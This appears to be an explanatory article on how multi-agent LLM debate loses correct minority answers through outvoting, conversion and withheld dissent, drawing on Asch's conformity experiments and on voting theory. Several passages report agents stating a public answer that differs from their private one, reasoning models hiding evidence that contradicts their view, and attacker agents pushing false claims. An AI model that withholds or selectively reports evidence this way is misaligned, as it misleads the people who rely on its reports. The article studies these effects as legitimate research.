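# Preserving correct minority views in deliberation among AI agents

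## How AI agents deliberate and how a correct minority is lost

Several language models can answer the same question, read one another's answers, and then settle on a single answer as a group. Researchers call each participant an agent, meaning a language model run with its own prompt and its own context (the text it can see) that can read and reply to the others' messages. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. Developers build these groups largely in the hope that one agent will notice another's mistake.

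Sometimes, though, one or two agents start with the right answer, most of the panel starts with a wrong one, and the group settles on the wrong one. The agents who were right are a correct minority. Losing their answer is an avoidable failure, because the panel had already produced it but didn't give it to the user.

### One debate, step by step

The most common procedure is multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave it its usual form, mostly with three agents and two rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the steps out formally. In the starting round each agent receives the question and produces an answer with its reasoning, without seeing anyone else's. In every later round $t$, agent $i$ produces a new response

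$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\; o_i^t,\; g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

where $l_i$ is the agent's language model, $P$ the debate prompt, $q$ the question, $o_i^t$ the other agents' responses from the round before, and $g_i^{t-1}$ the agent's own previous response. The prompt asks the agent to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to give an updated answer. After the last round a program takes the most common answer as the group's. (An older proposal, also called debate, has models argue in front of a judge who decides. Here the agents are peers and the vote decides.)

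In a hypothetical case, a panel of five agents must decide whether a changed database setting or an expired security certificate took down an online shop. All five have the same incident report, which points towards the database. Agent 1 also has a server log showing that the certificate expired a minute before the failure. The certificate is the correct answer. Agents 1 and 2 give it in the starting round, agent 2 by reasoning from the error message customers saw. Agents 3, 4 and 5 answer "database".

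In the exchange that follows, agent 1 reads one peer who agrees with it and three who disagree, while agent 3 reads two who agree and two who disagree. If agents responded only to the number of peers on each side, the correct agents would be under more pressure to switch than the incorrect ones. For the certificate to win the final vote, agents 1 and 2 must both keep their answers and at least one of the other three agents must switch.

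### Outvoted, converted or unstated

If no agent changes its answer, the majority outvotes the right answer by three to two. Discussion doesn't cause this loss, because a vote on the first answers would have had the same result. Voting works well when voters err independently, as the jury theorem assumes, but *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) points out that the errors of language-model voters are strongly correlated. Three agents that agree on "database" may therefore be repeating a single mistake. The remedy is to choose the panel better or to add a rule for overriding the majority.

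A correct minority can also be lost through conversion, when an agent is persuaded that the wrong answer is right. Agent 1 reads three explanations of how a database setting could bring down a shop and changes its answer to "database". It would still give that answer if asked alone afterwards, and agent 2 would now be outnumbered four to one. Wynn and colleagues ran three-agent panels drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models by today's standards. Their agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it.

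Exchanging full arguments doesn't reliably fix this. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) isolates 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting, and after seeing its peers' bare answers, but adopted a peer's answer once it read the reasoning. In 30% of them the agent went from wrong to right, in 34% from right to wrong, and in the rest from one wrong answer to another. Protecting against conversion means controlling what agents see and when, and keeping a record of their first answers. Without that record, the disagreement can be impossible to trace. In the experiments of *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a single round of debate was enough to erase it, so someone who inspects only the last round sees five agents agreeing and can't tell where they had differed.

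An agent with the right answer may also keep that answer, or the evidence for it, out of the discussion. Agent 1 may write "database" in the shared transcript but "certificate" when asked privately, which is called withholding. Or it may argue for the certificate without mentioning the log. In both cases, agents 3, 4 and 5 never see the information most likely to change their answer, and no voting rule can recover a fact that nobody has posted. The remedy is to collect answers privately and ask directly for unshared facts.

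Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured withholding by comparing each agent's public statement with its reply to a separate query, which told the agent that nobody would see the answer. (They treat the private reply as a measurement and make no claim about what a model really believes.) They also worked out when a small correct minority can grow. Three rates matter:

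- $c$, the withholding rate: how often an agent that faces a contrary majority states the majority's answer
- $a$, the internalization rate: how often an agent that does so gives the majority's answer in private as well
- $\gamma$, the net correction rate: how much more often agents who see dissent move to the right answer than away from it

The minority grows when voiced dissent wins over more agents than withholding and internalization lose, that is, when $(1-c)\gamma > ca$. Rearranging gives a critical withholding rate:

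$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, values from one of their simulations, $c^*$ is about 0.55. If agents hide their dissent more often than that, a small correct minority dies out. If $a$ is zero, the threshold rises to 1, because agents who merely keep quiet can still return to the right answer. The derivation assumes a large group, two options, and agents who each see at least three others, so for a panel of five it gives the direction of the effects but probably not their size.

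In their tests on nine models, agents gained less from discussion the further withholding rose above the threshold, as predicted. When the experimenters forced every agent facing a contrary majority to go along with it, the gain almost vanished. Forcing agents to be fully candid helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private. Telling agents to speak up therefore helps only if they are withholding their views. Mansuri and colleagues also saw reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) post the clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that contradicted it, as in the case of the unmentioned log.

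An agent that doesn't state its correct answer can end up abandoning it. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) tracks agents that held a true answer while attackers in the discussion pushed a false claim. After the round, 2.3% of the agents that had publicly corrected the claim privately believed it, compared with 39.7% of those that had endorsed it. This doesn't show that endorsing the claim causes the change, since the agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering, but a public concession is at least a warning sign.

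### Asch's experiments and two kinds of influence

Psychologists studied the same situation in people long before language models existed. The classic experiments are Solomon Asch's at Swarthmore College. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. The real subject sat near the end of the row and heard almost everyone else answer first. The task was easy. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), a fuller account, reports that people judging alone were right more than 99% of the time.

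When the majority was wrong, the 123 subjects went along with it in 36.8% of their answers. About a quarter never did. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), but two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Larger majorities added little. Later replications found somewhat less conformity in North America after the 1950s and some variation between cultures, but Macmillan's textbook section *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* reports considerable conformity wherever researchers have run the experiment.

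Subjects erred only a quarter as often when they had one ally who gave the right answer. (*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives a fall from about 32% to 5.5% for Asch's first report, published in 1951.) Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority cut errors to 9%. But when the ally joined the majority halfway through, subjects yielded about as often as if they had never had one. In the panel of five, agents 1 and 2 are each other's ally, so if one joins the majority, the other is left to face it alone.

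The subjects gave different reasons for yielding. Some concluded that they were wrong. Some didn't want to spoil the experimenter's results, and some wanted to hide what they took for a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, also from 1955, turned this into a distinction that researchers still use. A person who yields to normative influence is trying to fit in by meeting other people's expectations. A person who yields to informational influence is treating other people's answers as evidence about the world.

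Deutsch and Gerard separated normative from informational influence by changing the social setting of Asch's task. Subjects who sat face to face with the others averaged 7.08 errors out of a possible 24, while those who answered by pressing a button behind a partition averaged 5.92. Other subjects behind partitions could win theatre tickets if their group made few errors, and they averaged 12.47. The tickets created an obligation to the group but added no information about the lines, and errors more than doubled. The influence that remained under anonymity was, at least in large part, informational, and Deutsch and Gerard observed that a trusted measuring machine could influence a person in the same way. The distinction matters to a designer because hiding names can weaken normative influence, but informational influence continues as long as agents see the answers.

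### How far the comparison with people holds

The comparison holds fairly well as a description of behaviour. Hussain and Nielbo told 23 open-weight models that four peers agreed on a wrong answer (*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, 2026). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models dropped 22.8% of the answers they had got right alone. One correct dissenter among the peers lowered this to 15.3%, much as an ally reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, although Hussain and Nielbo attribute the effect to what the dissenter says rather than to the broken unanimity.

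Models also appear to yield to their peers in order to fit in. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display apples or bananas in a room, a question with no right answer. Four of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B) yielded to their peers' preference more often when told that the ballot was open, with names attached. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to names, but yielded much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a later evaluation. Attaching names to votes adds no evidence about which fruit to display, so it is hard to explain the extra yielding as models treating their peers' votes as evidence.

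But much of the apparent effect of social pressure in these experiments occurs even without a speaker. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, inserted a wrong answer six times into the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Their six small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to check again. The rate was 57.4% when the repeated answer was attributed to numbered persons and 79.4% when it was attributed to a panel of experts. For models of this size, repeated text accounts for most of the effect, and the attributed source raises or lowers it. Nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for the strongest current models.

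Those models also differ from Asch's subjects, some of whom still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 families to fill in blanks in sentences. When ten invented participants backed a word that the model sometimes chose on its own, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 percentage points. When they backed a word far in meaning from the model's favourite, its share did not rise. If this result carries over from word choice to questions of fact, a capable panel is more likely to lose its correct minority to a plausible error than to an absurd one.

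Agents also differ from people in memory. A person who yields still remembers having disagreed, but an agent has only what is in its context. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) hid an agent's own earlier answers to factual questions. This raised the rate at which the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers from 8% to 89% of questions, but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. Experiments on people would not predict these opposite effects, so human findings are best used as a source of remedies to test on the models in use.

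### Keeping right minorities without keeping wrong ones

Most minority answers are wrong, so it would be a mistake to protect all of them by telling agents never to change their answers. Suppose that five agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, on questions with two options. The minority is then right in 30% of three-to-two splits and about 7% of four-to-one splits.

Stubbornness also blocks the corrections that justify discussion. Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of telling a model to resist its peers or to weigh their answers more carefully, and those that protected right answers made the models worse at accepting corrections. The strongest published instruction, which asks the model to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Only asking the model to work through the question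 step by step before answering improved both, and only in subjects where the models could derive the answer. Dissent can also do harm. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a lone misinformed agent persuading peers who would otherwise have outvoted it.

The aim is therefore to keep a minority's answer when it is right and drop it when it is wrong, without knowing in advance which it is. Net gain measures how well a procedure does this. It is the number of wrong group answers the procedure corrects minus the number of right ones it spoils, divided by the total number of questions. A procedure can rescue many correct minority answers and still have a negative net gain. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* describes one such case, a language model arbiter that read whole debates and was wrong more often than right when it overruled the panel.

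## Measuring how often agents abandon correct answers

Designers can use net gain to see whether a procedure helps, but not to identify what to repair when it doesn't. One panel may score badly because its agents abandon correct answers, another because its agents ignore good corrections, and a repair for either panel would make the other worse. The subversion rate and the correction rate distinguish these cases. The subversion rate is the share of initially right agents that switch to a wrong answer after seeing a peer's wrong answer. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong agents that switch to the right answer after seeing a peer's right answer.

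### Why a higher correction rate can still lose answers

The subversion rate and the correction rate have different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. In an invented example, a developer collects 600 first answers, 400 right and 200 wrong, then shows each agent that was right at least one peer's wrong answer and each agent that was wrong at least one peer's right answer. Of the 400 agents that were right, 120 switch to a wrong answer, a subversion rate of 30%. Of the 200 that were wrong, 80 switch to the right answer, a correction rate of 40%. Although the correction rate is higher, the group ends with 40 fewer right answers, and its accuracy falls from 67% to 60%.

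If $p$ is the share of agents who start right, $s$ the subversion rate and $r$ the correction rate, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,s$$

so discussion adds right answers only when $r/s$ is larger than $p/(1-p)$. With two thirds of the agents right at the start, the correction rate has to be more than twice the subversion rate, or above 60% in the example. With 90% right it has to be more than nine times as high.

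The $p$ in this formula is accuracy on the questions where agents disagree, because when all agents agree, none can persuade another to switch. It can be far below overall accuracy. In the GPT-4o experiment described next, a single agent was right on 75% of all questions but on only 37% of the disputed ones.

### Changes that happen without any peers

An agent may also change its answer just because somebody asks again. To find out how much of the change comes from peers, a developer needs a control run in which the agent gets the same question, its own earlier answer and the same request to reconsider, but not its peers' answers.

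*Not All Flips Are Conformity* built its design around this control. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the analysis covers 1,040 of these, or 5,200 individual answers. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from the same first answer. The agent only reflected in the first condition, saw its peers' answers without their reasoning in the second, and saw both in the third.

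When agents reflected alone, 37% of the answers changed. This rose to 47% when agents saw only their peers' answers and to 51% when they saw their peers' full reasoning. Without the reflection-only control, a developer would have attributed all 2,436 changes in the answer-only condition to peers, although in 1,342 of those cases the agent also changed its answer when it reflected alone.

The researchers therefore count an agent as conforming only if it keeps its answer on reflection and then switches to a peer's answer after seeing it. They call this strict conformity and found it in 960 of the 3,277 stable answers, or 29.3%. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Their counts give a subversion rate of 20%, since 295 of the 1,466 stable agents that started right turned wrong. The correction rate is 38%, since 349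 of the 920 stable agents that started wrong and had at least one right peer turned right. That is enough to pass the test above narrowly.

The control matters even more for other models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtracting the reflection rate from the peer rate would give a negative estimate of peer influence. The paired definition avoids this problem. By the published counts, about 39% of Qwen3-Plus's stable answers and 22% of DeepSeek's moved to a peer's answer.

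The wording of the control prompt also affects how often an agent changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The control should therefore repeat the debate prompt word for word, without the peers' responses. It is probably worth running the control more than once, because an unstable agent can keep the same answer in a single run by chance.

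Hu and Qu argue for their speaker-free condition as a further control. They checked that added text alone doesn't explain its large effect. Their models abandoned only 19.7% of right answers after six neutral reminder lines, and only 15.2% after six lines asserting an option that didn't exist. They recommend reporting the plain re-ask rate, the rate without a speaker, the rate with labelled peers, and the difference between the last two. The reflection control is enough for deciding whether to let agents talk at all. The speaker-free control is useful when planning to hide names or status, because it shows how much influence would remain.

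### How many peers are right

An agent can't adopt the right answer from its peers if none of them offers it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 891 of the 1,811 stable agents that started wrong had no right peer, and only 205 had a majority of right peers. A low number of corrections may therefore be a poor measure of how open the agents are.

To measure how correct peers affect a wrong agent, the researchers took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent was stable and wrong, and wrote the bare answers of its four peers by hand. With no correct peer, the agent ended up right on 5.6% of the questions. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. Making one peer correct left the other three backing the same wrong answer, so the increase of 8.4 percentage points is the effect of a lone correct peer facing a united majority. Making a second peer correct added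 47.2 points, but it also broke up the majority, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The subversion rate depends just as strongly on how many peers initially agree with the agent. The table gives the share of stable agents that switched, grouped by how many of their four peers gave the same first answer as they did. Every wrong agent in the table had at least one peer with the right answer.

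| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right to wrong, bare answers | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, bare answers | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When an agent had the correct answer but no allies, it gave up that answer in about two thirds of cases if it saw only the other agents' answers, and almost always if it also read their reasoning. These results rest on just 98 cases, but those cases matter most for preserving correct minority views, and the overall subversion rate of 20% obscures them. Anyone measuring how often correct minorities give in should break the subversion rate down by number of allies.

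### From single answers to the group's answer

Better individual answers don't guarantee better group answers. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% at the start to 42.2% after reflection, 44.5% after agents saw only their peers' answers, and 45.9% after they saw their peers' full reasoning. The majority vote over all 4,900 questions improved much less, from 76.2% correct at the start to 77.35% after either reflection or full reasoning.

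Reflection corrected 130 group answers and made 75 wrong, a net gain of 1.1%. Compared with reflection, reading the peers' reasoning corrected another 107 and made another 107 wrong, for no net gain, while using 57% more tokens. A developer who compared only the first and last votes would have credited the debate with an improvement that the agents could have made without reading each other's reasoning. The test covered one round among copies of one model, so it doesn't settle what panels of different models or longer debates can do.

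The same researchers tried to protect correct answers by predicting which agents would adopt a peer's answer. Using only first-round information, their statistical model ranked an agent that would switch above one that wouldn't about 80% of the time. They then told the fifth of agents with the highest predicted risk of switching to judge independently. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0, so the instruction had no detectable benefit.

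The instruction worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to restrict it to agents they knew to be right, stable and at high risk. Accuracy in that group rose by 14.6 points. The answer key isn't available in deployment, and first-round information predicted harmful moves only weakly (about 66% on the same ranking measure). Stated certainty is also a poor substitute, because when Hu and Qu's models abandoned a right answer, they gave their new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92.

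### What makes agents yield more

Agents abandon correct answers more often when their peers have been right earlier in the discussion. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced BenchForm in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. It is a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions on which six scripted peers answer before the agent under test. They ran it on eleven models from 2024 or earlier. When the peers were unanimously wrong and there were no earlier rounds, the largest models from five families abandoned between 10% (Llama-3.1-405B) and 40% (Gemma-2-27B) of the answers they had got right alone, with an average of 23.5%. The average rose to 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds before giving a wrong answer.

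The highest average, 47.2%, came from the reverse arrangement, in which the peers had been wrong before and were now right. Weng and colleagues include these cases in their conformity rate, but the agents were abandoning a correct answer that their peers shared. This is distrust, and a measure that combines it with yielding to peers is misleading. BenchForm also lacks a reflection control, so some of the loss in every arrangement may be ordinary instability.

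Larger blocs of agreeing peers had more effect than longer histories. One dissenter usually made agents less likely to abandon correct answers, as in Asch's experiments, but for Qwen2-72B it raised the rate of abandonment from 30.0% to 39.9%.

Model size poorly predicts how often an agent abandons correct answers. Qwen2-7B abandoned 95% of its correct answers when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, while Qwen2-72B abandoned 29%, which suggests that larger models resist better. But Hu and Qu found the opposite trend among the smaller Qwen2.5 models. How much a model knows doesn't determine how often it gives in, either. *Believed but Not Said* describes two models that knew the same 85% of a set of facts, but one abandoned 25% under attack and the other abandoned 80%.

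In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams, usually of three models, logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. The agents debated one character at a time, and the researchers recorded whether each agent began in a correct or incorrect majority. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Among those that began in an incorrect majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the correct answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change in position, especially on the larger puzzles.

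Wu and colleagues also looked for what predicts a good result. Initial accuracy had the largest effect, and larger teams and early disagreement also helped. Showing the agents one another's confidence, changing the order of discussion and adding a second pass had no significant effect. Agents reached the right answer more than 90% of the time when they followed arguments that a judge model rated as sound, but in most cases less than 55% of the time when they didn't.

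Their debates raised group accuracy on four-character puzzles from 17% to 69%, a far larger gain than in the GPT-4o experiment. But the agents first solved each puzzle in one go, then worked through it character by character. There was no control in which a lone agent took the same steps, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the peers.

Bad arguments also persuade agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* presented one peer's wrong answer in several forms, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o looked susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer in 64% of cases, the answer with generic text that solved nothing in 78%, and the answer with a plausible wrong argument in 87%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20% for the bare answer, 12% with generic text, and 37% with the wrong argument.

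Studies also disagree on whether agents are easier to mislead or to correct. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) finds that, compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers increase harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers increase beneficial ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* finds instead that, among agents with the same number of allies, correction was about nine points more frequent than subversion. The studies use different peers and baselines, so developers shouldn't rely on either study's ratio and should measure both rates on the models they use.

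### Public and private answers

All these figures are based on the answers agents give, which may depend on who sees them. A developer can check for this by asking each agent for its answer privately after every round.

Mansuri and colleagues compute their withholding and internalization rates from the rounds in which an agent's previous private answer differs from the majority answer it can see. Suppose an agent has 100 such rounds, publicly states the majority's answer in 40, and also gives it privately in 30 of those. Its withholding rate is 40% and its internalization rate is 75%, but it hides a different private answer in only 10 rounds. The public and private answers come from separate calls on the same input, so the internalization rate measures how often they agree and doesn't show that stating the answer made the agent adopt it.

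The distinction between withholding and internalizing matters for newer models. In tests run in August and September 2026, reasoning models withheld less than the others but internalized more. When the researchers switched reasoning off in the same model, internalization fell and discussion helped more. The threshold for withheld dissent falls as internalization rises, so a developer can't conclude from low withholding alone that a team will recover easily.

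Agents can also privately accept a false answer without endorsing it publicly. In *Believed but Not Said*, ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three attackers among them kept pushing a false answer. The six models tested included Gemma 4, Qwen3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. The share of ordinary agents who privately gave the false answer at the end was 0.6% with no attacker, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three. In the three-attacker runs, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In most of the other turns, they publicly ignored the claim or hedged, so a reader of the transcript would have missed most of the private agreement.

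Timing complicates such comparisons because an agent that speaks early in a round hears several more messages before the private query, so it may have held the right answer when it spoke. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with first speakers, using the query before the round, and with last speakers, using the query after it, and found the same pattern in both.

It isn't clear which direction to expect in a new system. *Believed but Not Said* lists several studies in which agents agreed in public but kept their own view in private. One of these, *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), casts agents in roles such as senior professor and junior researcher, so that one of them faces social consequences for disagreeing openly. Plausibly, status encourages agents to agree in public, while a persistent claim affects their private answer, but no experiment here varies both.

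Changes in private answers should be compared with the no-peer control, just like changes in public ones. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate on public policy and moral trade-offs changed Qwen3.5-9B's private answers 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written ones. This gap does not by itself show hidden persuasion, because on the same topics the private answers changed up to 19 points less often with debate than with no communication.

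Asking an agent why it changed its answer is no substitute for measuring the change, because models often fail to report their peers' influence. When Weng and colleagues questioned models that had just followed their peers, Llama-3-70B reported the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260.

### Traces of the original answer inside an agent

Ni and Zou tested agents on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. They kept only the questions that each agent answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer in 8% of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%.

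The intermediate step here is Spain, a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Ni and Zou checked whether the agents that yielded still represented it. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The Jacobian lens estimates how the numbers at a middle layer would affect the final output and turns them into a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce. The researchers took this ranking as the agent began its second answer and checked whether "Spain" was in the top 100 of at least 128,000 vocabulary entries. They subtracted the result for an unrelated country, so a score of 0 means the intermediate word made the top 100 no more often than chance, and 1 means it did every time.

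In agents that had just given the peers' answer, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama. It is tempting to conclude that the first three still believed their original answer, but Ni and Zou reject that reading, and their other results show why:

- The question itself leads to Spain. When the researchers hid the agent's first answer, yielding agents of all four models still showed the trace (0.25 to 0.43), so a model can work out the premise afresh without holding on to any earlier view.
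- The same agents also represented the premise behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.21 and 0.16 in the first three models. An agent that represents both Spain and Italy hasn't thereby taken a side.
- The trace didn't always affect what the agent said. Artificially strengthening it brought back the original answer in up to 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, but in at most 4% with Gemma and never with Llama.

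A missing trace also proves little. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer whatever they thought, the score fell close to zero in three of the models, even though nobody had tried to persuade the agents. Voting on the internal readings was also no more accurate than voting on the stated answers. In free debates among three copies of each model, votes on the internal readings were right 69% to 79% of the time after one round, compared with 71% to 81% for votes on the stated answers. For now, the method may be useful as a warning that a consensus has less support than it appears to have.

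The experiment's most practical result, which can be measured without a lens, is that hiding an agent's first answer changes how often it yields. Qwen3.5-4B yielded far more and Llama less, while yielding rose from 39% to 73% in Qwen3.6-27B and from 25% to 36% in Gemma. A subversion rate therefore applies only to agents that see as much of their own history as they did in the test. Response anonymization changes this condition by removing the labels that identify an agent's own answer, so a developer who adopts it should measure the rate again.

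### When there is no answer key

Subversion and correction rates require known answers, and many panels discuss policy or planning questions that have none. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the discussion process instead. Its measures include how often agents move towards their peers' positions, how evenly influence is spread, and whether disagreement fades gradually or collapses. A judge model rates the reasoning behind agents' changes of position, and these ratings are used to weight some of the measures.

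For influence, they count how often other agents adopt each agent's previous answer and convert the counts into shares $p_a$ that add up to 1. With $A$ agents,

$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 + \frac{\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}$$

The result is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. The balance score falls to about zero when the entire drop in disagreement happens in one round.

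Pitre and colleagues report that their measures match human judgments of debates better than consensus or a judge model's overall score does. On questions with known answers, debates with a healthier process ended in correct results more often, particularly where a panel recovered from a wrong majority.

But these measures don't show whether a correct minority won or lost. In the panel of five that disagreed about the shop failure, agents 1 and 2 were right. If they win over the other three in a single round, they share all the influence, and the asymmetry is 0.57. If the three wrong agents win over agents 1 and 2 instead, those three share the influence, and the asymmetry is 0.32. The balance score is about zero either way, so the debate that loses the right answer looks healthier. A developer who needs to know which is happening can mix in similar questions with known answers and measure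 subversion on those.

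## Deciding whether agents should discuss or only vote

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers is to take a majority vote. Every discussion starts with the agents' initial answers, so a developer could take that vote before the agents read each other's messages. Discussion takes more computation than voting, so it is worth running only if it produces better answers.

### What a majority vote can achieve

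The classic case for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. Every voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right says nothing about the others. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For $n$ voters it is

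$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time give these results:

| Voters who are right | Share of questions | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | right |
| 4 | 25.9% | right |
| 3 | 34.6% | right |
| 2 | 23.0% | wrong |
| 1 | 7.7% | wrong |
| 0 | 1.0% | wrong |

The majority is right on 68.3% of questions, which is better than any single voter. On another 30.7%, only one or two voters are right, so nearly every wrong majority overrules someone who had the correct answer. Adding voters improves accuracy slowly, with the majority right 75.3% of the time among eleven such voters and 84.6% among twenty-five.

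Adding voters makes a majority vote less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a panel of five is right on 31.7% of questions, a panel of eleven on 24.7% and a panel of twenty-five on 15.4%. In the panel of five, a correct minority is outvoted on 60.5% of questions. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) measured a similar decline with copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which saw only a part of the evidence that favoured a wrong option. A vote among five copies was right on 7.7% of questions, and a vote among thirty on 1.0%.

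That task had four options. With more than two options, a large enough vote finds the right answer as long as it is the single most likely one, even if each voter gives it less than half the time. But *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a guarantee that requires more than $K/\Delta^2$ voters, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Delta$ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 voters, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a panel of five.

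Independence is the harder assumption to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never talk can still share evidence and habits of thought, and copies of one model reading the same prompt share nearly all of both. A more realistic version of the theorem lets the voters' accuracy vary with the question. Suppose the evidence misleads all five agents on a fifth of the questions, and each agent is right 20% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest. Majority voting raises accuracy to 94.2% on the ordinary questions and lowers it to 5.8% on the misleading ones, for 76.5% overall. Adding more voters cannot raise the total above 80%. Correct minorities are most common on the misleading questions, so that is where discussion would have to help.

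### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues argue that discussion doesn't, by itself, make agents more likely to be right. Their argument uses a simple model in which an agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each option. An agent with a count of 3 for "certificate" and 2 for "database" answers "certificate" with probability 3/5. (Formally, it draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts and then draws an answer from that set. The two steps together give 3/5.) After each round the agent adds 1 to an option for every agent that chose it, itself included:

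$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s list of counts after round $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ records how many agents gave each answer in the previous round. The agent's belief in the right answer, $p_{i,t}$, is that answer's count in $\alpha_{i,t}$ divided by the list's total.

One update is easy to check by hand. Five identical agents start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each has a belief of 60%. If $X$ of them answer correctly, every agent's new belief is $(3+X)/10$. On average three of the five answer correctly, so the expected new belief is 6/10, the same as before. The general proof is just as short. If an agent's counts add up to $S$, it reads $n$ answers, and the agents it reads have the same average belief $p$ as its own, then its expected new belief is

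$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Each agent's belief is a martingale here, so its expected value stays the same after any number of rounds.

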